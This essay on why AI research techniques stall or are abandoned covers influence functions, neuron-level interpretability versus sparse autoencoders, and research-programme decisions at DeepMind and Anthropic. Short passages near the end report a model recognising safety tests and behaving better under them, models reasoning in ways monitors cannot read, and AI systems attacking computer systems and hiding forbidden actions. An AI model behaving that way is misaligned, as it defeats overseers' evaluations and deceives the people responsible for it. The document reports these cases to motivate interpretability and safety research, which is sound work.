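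Critics had doubted that such wiring diagrams were possible or would be useful. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the main report on the fly, attributes this scepticism largely to the lack of technology. The new instruments showed only that the diagrams were possible. Biologists have had the worm's diagram since 1986 and still can't predict everything the worm does from it, partly because a diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes.

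### Revivals that did not happen

Greedy layer-wise pretraining is a counterexample to the pattern in these cases, where a stalled technique recovers once the right input arrives. It trains a deep network one layer at a time from the bottom up, and each new layer learns to model the outputs of the layer below without labels. The whole network then trains on labelled data. The layer-by-layer stage gave the network good starting weights at a time when bad ones often ruined training. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) describes the technique as one of the most common ways to train deep networks, and usually better than starting from random weights.

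Pretraining then fell out of use while data and computing power were growing quickly. *Representation Learning* reports that it added little or nothing when labels were plentiful and training lasted long enough. In 2013 *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* noted that the best results no longer depended on pretraining, although a review of several papers still found that it made training easier and improved results on new data. By 2014 the leading image-recognition systems had stopped using it.

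Layer-wise pretraining became unnecessary as resources grew. It had compensated for scarce labels and poor starting weights, and researchers later solved both problems more directly. The broader idea of learning from unlabelled data returned with language models, which first learn to predict ordinary text. But these models train all their layers together, so the layer-wise method has not returned.

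In the 1960s Rosenblatt also studied memory transfer, the idea that an extract from the brain of a trained rat could pass on what the rat had learned. Histories of AI dwell on his perceptrons because they eventually led to a revival and memory transfer did not.

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded. Suppose 100 techniques stall and 10 of them later recover. If historians write about all 10 recoveries but only 5 of the 90 failures, two-thirds of the techniques in their books will have recovered, although the true recovery rate is 10 percent.

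The same bias affects the search for signs of a coming revival, because supporters of failed techniques also name missing inputs. Suppose that 10 of 100 techniques recovered, and that somebody could name a missing input at the time for 9 of those 10 and for 45 of the 90 that failed. Then only 9 of the 54 techniques with a named missing input recovered, or about 17 percent, compared with 10 percent of all the techniques. Those with a named missing input recovered a little more often, but most of them still failed. Denicoff told Olazaran that researchers had often asked for just one more year or one more million dollars. In Denicoff's view, most research programmes made 80 or 90 percent of their progress within a few years.

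### Testing a missing input on a small scale

Researchers who think an input is missing can often test the idea with a small experiment. They should name the input, predict which result it will improve, then vary the input and see whether that result improves. "More resources" is too vague a candidate, because almost any outcome would fit it.

The early perceptron experiments included trials of larger machines and longer running times. Minsky and Papert wrote that these changes seldom helped much, and that perceptrons worked well on very simple problems but got worse quickly as the tasks became harder. This was good evidence that the main limitation of a single-layer perceptron was not its size.

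Adding a layer gave a more promising result. In 1962 Widrow reported successful experiments with a network of three units in one layer and one in the next, all trainable. His group trained the network by a rule of thumb, which they never developed into a reliable method for larger networks. The experiments supported further work on training, but they couldn't show whether finding a good algorithm would take one year or 24.

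When the missing input doesn't exist yet, researchers can sometimes produce its output by hand. The exclusive-or network with hand-picked weights shows what a training algorithm would have to find, and the hand-traced worm diagram shows what automatic tracing would have to produce. If the handmade version doesn't do what researchers want, the missing input probably won't help.

Testing several levels of an input is better than testing only with and without it. *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances* (Paine, Khorrami and colleagues, 2014) varied the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images in a small image-recognition task. Pretraining helped when the ratio was high and hurt when it was low, which suggests that the technique would keep becoming less useful as people labelled more images. Testing at several levels was similarly informative for models of the visual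 cortex, where only one of two networks improved with more images.

A comparison should give the rival method the same extra input. On telephone speech, Gaussian mixture models also improved with more data, so an experiment that gave more data only to neural networks would have exaggerated the networks' advantage.

A small experiment may show no benefit from an input that helps only in larger amounts. The addition network's error, for example, began to fall steeply at about 415 examples. An experiment may also show no benefit if two inputs are missing and it supplies only one, so researchers should vary the most likely candidates together as well as separately. If a small experiment does show a benefit, it may not carry over to larger problems, which is what Minsky and Papert feared for neural networks.

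Supplying a missing input often improves a technique only partly. For example, further training on chat data closed only half the performance gap between Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders and a linear probe. The rest of such a gap may have another cause, which more of the same input would not remove.

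## Techniques rejected on faulty tests

Researchers sometimes abandon a technique because a test measured the wrong thing. This is largely what happened to influence functions, which estimate how a single training example changed a model. It may also have happened to the most direct way of studying a network, examining its neurons one at a time. Many researchers gave up on neurons around 2023 and turned to sparse autoencoders, but several groups returned to neurons in 2026.

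### How influence functions work

Suppose a model makes a strange prediction, and its developers want to know which training examples caused it. They could delete one example, train the model again and compare the predictions, then do the same for every other example. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, takes far too much computation for a large model. An influence function uses the finished model to estimate how deleting each example would change the prediction, without retraining.

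Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017. If developers remove a training example z, the estimated change in the model's loss on a test example t is

change in loss on t ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes as each weight changes, so it shows which way the weights will move once z no longer holds them back. H, the Hessian, is a table describing how sharply the average training loss curves. Its inverse turns the push from removing z into a distance, since the same push moves the weights further where the loss is flat than where it is steep. The gradient ∇L(t) then converts that movement into a change in the loss on t.

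For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, always predicts the number w, and has a loss of ½(w − x)² on a number x. Trained on 100 numbers that average 3, it settles on w = 3. One of the numbers is 6. Its gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing it will change w by −3/100, or −0.03. The other 99 numbers average 2.9697, so the true change is −0.0303. On a test number of 2, the predicted change in loss is −0.03 and the true change is −0.0298.

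The estimate is this good because the loss has one lowest point and curves upward around it. A neural network's loss usually has flat directions, in which the weights can move without changing the loss. H then has no inverse, so researchers make it invertible by adding a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. They also have to approximate H⁻¹, because H has one entry for every pair of weights.

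### The finding that influence functions were fragile

Koh and Liang had shown that the method worked on one small image network with 2,600 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested it on larger networks. They removed training examples one at a time, continued training from the finished weights each time, and measured how well the formula had ranked the examples by their effect. They used rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

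On a tiny network that classified flowers, the correlation was 0.97 when training included a penalty on large weights and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening a similar network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For handwritten digits, it was 0.87 on Koh and Liang's small network but only 0.22 on ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both test images.

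The ImageNet experiment also contained a sign that the test was at fault. Removing one of 1.2 million training photographs should hardly change the model. But when Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes through the complete data, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Their retraining runs were also two passes long, so the extra training could easily have hidden the effect of a missing photograph. They recognised that this made their ground truth noisy and suggested removing groups of images instead, but their main conclusion was still that deep learning needed better influence estimates.

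### A different target for influence functions

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the gap between the formula and retraining into five parts:

| Part | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from random weights can reach a different solution, while the formula considers only solutions near the finished model |
| Proximity gap | Damping keeps the weights close to their finished values |
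| Non-convergence gap | If the original training stopped early, retraining also improves the model in ways unrelated to the missing example |
| Linearisation error | The formula replaces a curve with a straight line |
| Solver error | The program only approximates H⁻¹ |

Only linearisation error and solver error are mistakes in the calculation. The three gaps arise because retraining and the formula measure different things. The gaps caused most of the disagreement across tasks that included image classification and language modelling, and in most networks the two errors were at least ten times smaller.

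Bae and colleagues therefore proposed another target, the proximal Bregman response function. To calculate it, researchers train the finished network further so that it does worse on the example they want to remove, while penalising changes to its weights and to its other predictions. The result shows how this network would change if it lost what it had learned from the example and otherwise stayed much the same.

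They then compared the formula's estimates with retraining and with the new target. The correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits were:

| Network | Retraining from random weights | Retraining from finished weights | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
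| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They removed only 20 examples for each network. In a sample that small, two unrelated quantities would often have a correlation of 0.4 or more in either direction, so most of the retraining figures are hard to distinguish from chance. The agreement with the new target is much too strong to be chance. It is weaker when measured by rank correlation (0.52 for LeNet and 0.76 for ResNet-20), which matters to anyone who wants a list of the most influential examples.

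One could object that Bae and colleagues chose the new target to fit the formula. The formula approximates that target by design, so a close match shows that the approximation works but not that the target is worth knowing. They reply that people mostly use influence functions to find influential or mislabelled examples, which doesn't require predicting the result of retraining exactly, and that the new target is also useful for finding them.

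That is a good answer for those uses. It doesn't help someone who wants to know how a model would have turned out if its developers had never collected a certain document, and Basu and colleagues' negative result still holds for that question. Removing many examples at once also remains a problem, because linearisation error rises sharply.

The new target also made the method easier to improve. Researchers had often judged influence functions indirectly, for example by how many deliberately corrupted labels the functions detected, so it was hard to tell whether a better solver had helped. Now they could compare each estimate with a quantity they could calculate.

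Roger Grosse, one of Bae's co-authors, later led *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which adopted the new target and extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, 20 million times as many as Koh and Liang's network had. *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) also accepted the new target, describing influence functions as a closer approximation to it than to true retraining. The formula's accuracy had therefore reached a ceiling for predicting retraining, but had only stalled for the uses most people had in mind.

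### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Interpretability researchers usually use "neuron" to mean a hidden unit of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each layer of a language model. Each neuron computes one number from the activation entering the MLP, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer.

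In 2023 two projects seemed to show that trying to interpret individual neurons was hopeless. OpenAI had a language model write explanations of neurons, and by the project's most generous measure only about 1.7 percent were interpretable. Bricken and colleagues, in a paper published by Anthropic, scored the neurons of their one-layer model on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The researchers concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding".

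Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did better on similar tests, but part of their advantage could have come from a filter. An SAE latent has a learned offset, nearly always negative, that keeps it at zero unless its input is fairly strong. Neurons had no such filter, so raters also saw their weak and noisy activations. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* checked this by removing the offset from the latents. They still scored significantly higher than neurons and random directions, so the filter did not explain the whole advantage.

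However, the scores are weak evidence. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs can get similar interpretability scores whether the language model is trained or has random weights.

Some comparisons had also measured neurons in the wrong place. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work on circuits, the sets of components behind a particular behaviour, had compared SAE latents with the coordinates of the MLP's output. Each of those coordinates is a sum over all the neurons in the layer, whose individual activations exist one step earlier.

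Arora and colleagues looked for circuits that make the verb agree with the subject, as in "The parents are". They kept a small set of components, replaced the activations of the others with their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived. For example, if a model with every component averaged has no preference, and the full model prefers "are" to "is" by 4 points while the circuit prefers it by 3.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9.

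In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. SAE latents still did slightly better than neurons, but the gap disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to a more accurate method for estimating each component's importance. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness. The language model was the same throughout, so the improvement came entirely from the change in measurement.

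### The return to neurons in 2026

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. By the same estimate, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

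A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Many modern models use gated neurons, which take two readings of the input, g and u, and output

a = SiLU(g) · u

where SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g is 3, the neuron's activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3 and u is 2, it is only −0.3. A gated neuron can therefore respond strongly to two different kinds of input and push the residual stream in opposite directions. Someone who looks at both signs together may see two unrelated jobs where each pole has only one.

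Cammarata thinks many of the seemingly arbitrary mixtures of things that neurons detect developed gradually. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The list looks random to anyone who didn't see the order in which it developed.

In November, Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many separate MLPs, called experts. On each token, they kept the most strongly activated 7.8 percent of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

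Whether 2.9 percent is small depends on how much of the loss a better model could remove. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a 70-billion-parameter model has a loss of about 1.98, of which 0.16 is reducible. An increase of 2.9 percent would be 0.057, more than a third of the reducible part. Qwen is a different model trained on different data, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, but it suggests that the weak activations contribute something to the model's predictions.

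Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate it. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because random text will rarely mention the subject a neuron responds to, such as Colorado. Predicting how strongly each token activates the neuron is harder. When they switched a neuron off, replacing its strong activations with predicted ones repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

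The study includes baselines that use random directions. Claims of this kind need them because, for almost any direction, an agent may find a plausible theme in the texts that activate it. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that most have one function that matters much more than any other.

Later that month, researchers working with Anthropic judged neurons by their outputs instead of by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" to the residual stream when the text is about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. An older automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, but its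 output is the same both times. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

To read the outputs, they used the Jacobian lens, a new technique for finding which concepts an activation represents. The lens averages gradients over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some tokens corrupt this average. Their improved version works mostly by discarding the groups of activations that give poor readings. The 1 percent figure could therefore change as the lens improves.

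In their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

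Neurons performed worse than trained classifiers, much as SAEs performed worse than linear probes. But neurons need no labels or training, so they could be useful when nobody has collected examples yet. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Whether the models, the tools or the definition changed

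The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent doesn't measure progress, because the two projects used different models, tools and ideas of what counts as an interpretable neuron. There is separate evidence that each of these differences matters.

The clearest evidence that the models have changed comes from image recognition. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, the network behind much of the early work on polysemantic neurons, with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version. If the ratings are sound, ordinary faults in the old architecture made its neurons hard to interpret, and this looked like a general property of neural networks. The result doesn't show how much language models have changed since 2023.

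Arora and colleagues used one model throughout, so their result is due to better tools. Tools also affect the descriptions of individual neurons. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions, but in many of the puzzling cases it was detecting that "boat" would come next. The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

The definition matters most for weak activations. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 passages, 100 of them strongly. Those 100 are all about the Titanic, while the rest cover other voyages, steam engines and assorted subjects. A rater who reads the strongest 100 will conclude that the neuron responds to the Titanic, but one who reads ten of the 1,000 at random will see about one that mentions it, and may well give up looking for a pattern.

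*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured this effect while holding the model and the test fixed. It compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. A transcoder uses a sparse code to predict an MLP's output from its input. On their strongest activations, neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as interpretable as transcoder features. When the sample covered the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores.

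Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and treats it as a rough indication. Concentrating on strong activations is reasonable, because Tigges and colleagues found that they have most of the effect on later layers. But it narrows the claim, since most neurons may have one main function when strongly active while their weak activations remain a mixture.

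A fairer comparison would apply the 2026 tools and definition to the 2023 models, and the 2023 rubric to Qwen3-32B. If the 2023 models also scored around 90 percent, researchers rejected neurons because of a bad test. If they still scored close to zero, the rejection was right at the time and the models have since improved.

### Objections from other texts and larger models

The results may depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is meant to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so success on ordinary text proves little. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on nonsense, jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts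 the model's behaviour better than a simple baseline, which is just reading the prompt.

This is a serious concern when one of a neuron's functions is rare. Tigges and colleagues report a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. If a second function accounts for one in 500 of a neuron's strong activations, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 82 percent of the time. An auditor looking for dangerous behaviour would care about such rare cases.

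Another objection concerns scale, since Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figure comes from one model. inneratom-ai therefore measured 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it had to keep about 286,000, compared with about 14,000 in the smallest. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, single-MLP models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

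Nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every token, so readable neurons alone would not make a whole model readable. This count is consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons, because a single grammatical choice requires far less of a model than predicting any text almost as well as before. AI agents could do much of the reading, but someone would still have to combine their descriptions into an explanation.

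The figure of 7.8 percent also excludes the shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left that expert intact, so counting its neurons raises the share they kept to about 18 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the same limit.

A model's router may also create some of the apparent order. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons in each expert seemed to respond to only a few kinds of token, mostly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The router in Goodfire's model relies much less on what the token is, so the same may not be true there. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90 percent claim directly.

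### What readable neurons would mean for sparse autoencoders

If neurons are readable, researchers have much less reason to train a dictionary on MLPs. Neurons are parts of the model, so a description based on all of them has no reconstruction error, and nobody has to fit a new dictionary at each stage of training. Researchers working on MLPs would not need to find out whether better SAEs could remove the remaining error.

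Dictionaries may also have been relearning individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 public transcoders and found many features that closely matched a single neuron, in the input they responded to and in the vector they wrote. These features were a minority of each dictionary but typically made up around half of all feature activations in late layers. In the transcoders for Gemma 3, their share ranged from 58 percent in the smallest model to 83 percent in the largest.

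Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that only these neuron features recur reliably when the transcoder is retrained. Their own figures support this better for narrow transcoders than for wide ones. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, 78 percent of the features that recurred in a second run matched a neuron, but with 1 million features only 48 percent did. Wide transcoders therefore seem to learn thousands of other repeatable features, although these are active less often.

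Their comparison of predictions suggests that reconstruction error can be a misleading measure. They kept only the most active neurons, passed the MLP's output through one learned linear map, and ran the rest of the model on the result. This left much more variance unexplained than transcoders did, yet the model's predictions stayed closer to the original. Some of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because they trained the map to preserve the predictions, while a standard transcoder is trained only to match the MLP's output.

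Transcoders were clearly better at representing specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, checking whether the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase. Transcoders passed this test for 75.6 percent of phrases and neurons for almost none. Yet the neurons had an average AUC of 0.988 at detecting the phrases, so a high probing score did not mean that any neuron represented the phrase. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the neurons passed for 20.1 percent of phrases. Having more neurons may therefore provide some of the detail that researchers now use dictionaries to get.

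The early layers also remain difficult. Features that match a neuron are rare there, possibly because the neurons are more polysemantic.

We also can't infer from readable neurons what happens in the residual stream, where researchers train many of their SAEs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find something like superposition in the stream even if the neurons don't have it. All the neurons in a large model, often more than a million, write to a stream with only a few thousand coordinates, so compression is much more useful there. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A coordinate of the stream has no special connection to any neuron, so reading it directly would repeat the mistake that Arora and colleagues found in the earlier comparisons of MLP outputs.

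## How research groups decide whether to continue

Researchers who gave up on individual neurons in 2023 had to base that decision on the tests and models available that year. Every group that assigns people and computing power faces the same problem, because the evidence that would settle the matter tends to arrive after the budget is set. Philosophers of science have looked for rules to guide such decisions, with limited success.

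### Progressive, degenerating and stagnant programmes

Around 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single theories. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) explains that a programme has a hard core of claims that its members won't give up, and a protective belt of supporting hypotheses that they adjust when results go against them. In SAE research, the hard core might be the claim that an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The sparsity rule, the width and the training text belong to the belt, so researchers change those when an SAE does badly.

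Every programme makes such adjustments. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions, at least some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain results after the event. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind suggested that their SAEs did badly at detecting harmful requests because they had not been trained on real chats. That explanation counts as progress only if it leads to a new prediction, such as that training on chat data will close the gap. Training on chat data closed about half of it.

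Lakatos allowed progress to be intermittent and set no time limit for abandoning a research programme, because a losing programme can recover. Paul Feyerabend objected in 1975 that this lets researchers wait forever. If a year without success is acceptable, he asked, "why not wait a bit longer?" Lakatos wanted criteria for dropping programmes, but he accepted that nobody can be sure of a programme's state except in hindsight. His scheme is therefore more useful to a historian than to a group planning next year's work.

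Branahl proposes a third category, the stagnant programme, for research that has stopped making empirical progress through no fault of its own. (This is a different sense from the stagnation of benchmark scores.) A stagnant programme meets four criteria:

- Its members regard the lack of empirical progress as a problem, by the standards of their own discipline.
- No rival programme is doing better.
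- The obstacle is an outside limit, such as an experiment that nobody can yet build or afford. It is not a false assumption, a badly posed question, a faulty method or a subject with nothing left to discover.
- Progress would still be valuable, as continued funding and new recruits suggest.

Branahl has fundamental physics in mind, where some theories have gone decades without an experiment that could test them. He suggests the remaining lifetime of the people who formulated the theory as a cautious time limit, though he gives no universal one.

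These criteria would have given the wrong answer about neural networks in 1970, when the technique had only stalled. Neural networks failed the criteria about rivals and continued support because symbolic AI was thriving and the money and recruits had gone elsewhere. The criterion about outside limits helps most in telling a ceiling from a stall, but a group can apply it only if it already knows what the obstacle is. The obstacle was obvious for wiring diagrams of brains, because tracing neurons by hand clearly took too long. Researchers disagree about what the obstacle is for SAEs.

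SAEs also have rivals, including a return to neurons and the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, introduced the latter. One language model describes an activation in words, a second reconstructs the activation from that description, and the two train together to make the reconstruction accurate. AI investigators using this tool did better than baselines at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. By Branahl's criteria, SAE research would then be degenerating relative to its rivals. A better rival is a reason to switch tools, but it doesn't show whether the old tool could still improve.

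### What a quiet decade proves

A long period without a breakthrough is evidence of a ceiling, but its strength depends on how many people were trying. Suppose a technique is equally likely to have stalled or to have reached its ceiling. If it has stalled, breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of r a year, so the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt). If it has reached its ceiling, there will certainly be none. After t quiet years, Bayes' rule gives

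chance of a stall = e^(−rt)/(1 + e^(−rt))

If r is 0.1 per year, e^(−1) is about 0.37, so ten quiet years lower the chance of a stall from 50 percent to about 27 percent. If nine-tenths of the researchers leave at the start and the rate falls in proportion, to 0.01, the same ten quiet years lower the chance only to about 47.5 percent.

| Effort during the quiet period | Chance of a stall after 10 years | After 30 years |
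|---|---|---|
| Full | 27% | 5% |
| Half | 38% | 18% |
| One-tenth | 47.5% | 43% |

Only the product of r and t matters, so ten years at a tenth of the effort count as much as one year at full effort. When researchers abandon a technique, new results stop appearing, and people later cite the lack of results as proof that the technique had reached its ceiling.

When researchers abandon a technique, their departure may be evidence that it has reached its ceiling, since they may have seen discouraging results. If so, anyone who counts both the departures and the lack of new papers afterward as evidence is counting the same results twice.

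The rate of breakthroughs need not fall in proportion to effort. If the most productive researchers stay, it might fall only with the square root of effort, and the chance that the technique has only stalled would drop to 42 percent. Help can also come from outside the field, as it did for neural networks when chip makers improved graphics processors for video games. Nobody knows the rate in advance. If breakthroughs come once in 50 years even at full effort, a decade without one lowers the chance of a stall only to 45 percent.

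Google DeepMind relied on tests, rather than the time since the last breakthrough, when it decided to reduce its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs had attracted wide attention for only about 18 months. If a stalled technique has a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough each year, 18 months without one is weak evidence that it has reached its ceiling.

### Three decisions at two companies

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team at DeepMind would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. They had hypothesized that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious tasks, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, they should already make something new possible. The results were unfavorable to SAEs both in their own experiment on harmful intent and in other groups' work on probing, steering and removing knowledge. The positive results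 with clear baselines came mostly from niche or contrived settings.

That hypothesis is reasonable but not always true, because a technique that needs one more part may be useless until someone develops that part. Correlated mutations, for example, did little for protein structure prediction until researchers developed better methods of analysis. The test works better for a technique like the SAE, which researchers can already run at full scale on large models.

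Smith and colleagues doubted that all the known flaws in SAEs could be fixed, and weren't sure that a true set of concepts exists for an SAE to find. But they did not say that SAEs had reached a ceiling, and wrote that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". They cited Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful sign, because a fairly small change to the training loss seemed to have greatly reduced the absorption of general latents by more specific ones.

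The team mainly argued that SAEs deserved fewer people, even if they kept improving. A large share of the field had worked on SAEs in the hope that they would transform the rest of interpretability, and that now looked unlikely. The team planned to study other things, including models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. It recommended that those who stayed with SAEs choose a known flaw, work out its cause, and check that a proposed change reduces it, instead of continuing to trade sparsity against reconstruction error.

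In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), the same team described a broader change. They wrote that they had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. They would work on problems that mattered for the safety of advanced AI and measure their progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal.

Their motivating example came from Anthropic. On existing safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0 percent of the time, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts describing a test and prompts describing a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method, despite years of work aimed partly at finding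 better directions in activation space.

Nanda and colleagues also explained that they learned little from their SAE research at first because they measured progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, without knowing how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda admitted to having learned little in the first half of 2024. The group learned more from practical tasks, which showed that SAEs help most when researchers don't yet know which concept they are looking for.

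The team again weighed usefulness against effort, and judged that SAEs were of some use but not enough to justify so much of the field's effort. Its judgement of complete reverse-engineering was closer to a claim about limits. It described that goal as still far out of reach, though it could not rule out success with more time. A few months earlier, Rob Wiblin had introduced an interview with Nanda on the *80,000 Hours* podcast by saying that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

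Anthropic's leaders had been more hopeful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that recent advances meant people might understand AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. This doesn't directly contradict DeepMind's decision, because Amodei was writing about interpretability in general and DeepMind's first announcement was about one technique.

Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's team had also changed direction. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

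Several of Lindsey's reasons concern events outside interpretability. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, which increased demand for researchers who could find out why.

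These reasons are judgements that other work is more urgent. They would hold even if the older research were going well, so they are not evidence about a ceiling. DeepMind's decision of March 2025 rested largely on disappointing results, which are evidence about a ceiling.

A research group's decision to leave a technique is weak evidence that the technique has reached its ceiling, because the group may have a better project. Suppose a year of work on a stalled technique has a 10 percent chance of producing a breakthrough worth 8 points, while another project will certainly produce 1 point. The year is worth 0.8 points on average if the group is certain the technique has only stalled, and 0.4 if it thinks a stall and a ceiling are equally likely. The other project is worth more in both cases, so an outsider who sees the group switch can't tell which it believed.

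Work on a technique can continue after a group lowers its priority. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme were still presenting a new kind of SAE in the company's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026, and DeepMind kept SAEs as one tool among several.

### The case for persisting

Critics of the pragmatic approach argue that it judges research too early. One commenter on DeepMind's post wrote that nobody could have explained in advance how the work of Newton or Darwin would change the world, and that researchers who must justify each project by its practical effect won't attempt anything comparable. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true and say their own team disagrees about it. But they argue that open-ended research already attracts too many people, because researchers enjoy it. They therefore think the next person to choose a project should lean towards practical work,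 though some of the field should continue with basic science.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique from 2026, objects that researchers compare interpretability methods with black-box methods, which don't look inside the model and so avoid the extra work that interpretability requires. It argues that research then survives only if it beats black-box methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This objection is fair if understanding is the goal. A biologist wouldn't reject a correct account of how a drug works because a simple trial predicts more accurately who will recover. But researchers who claim to understand a model still have to show it, for instance by making a prediction that could have failed.

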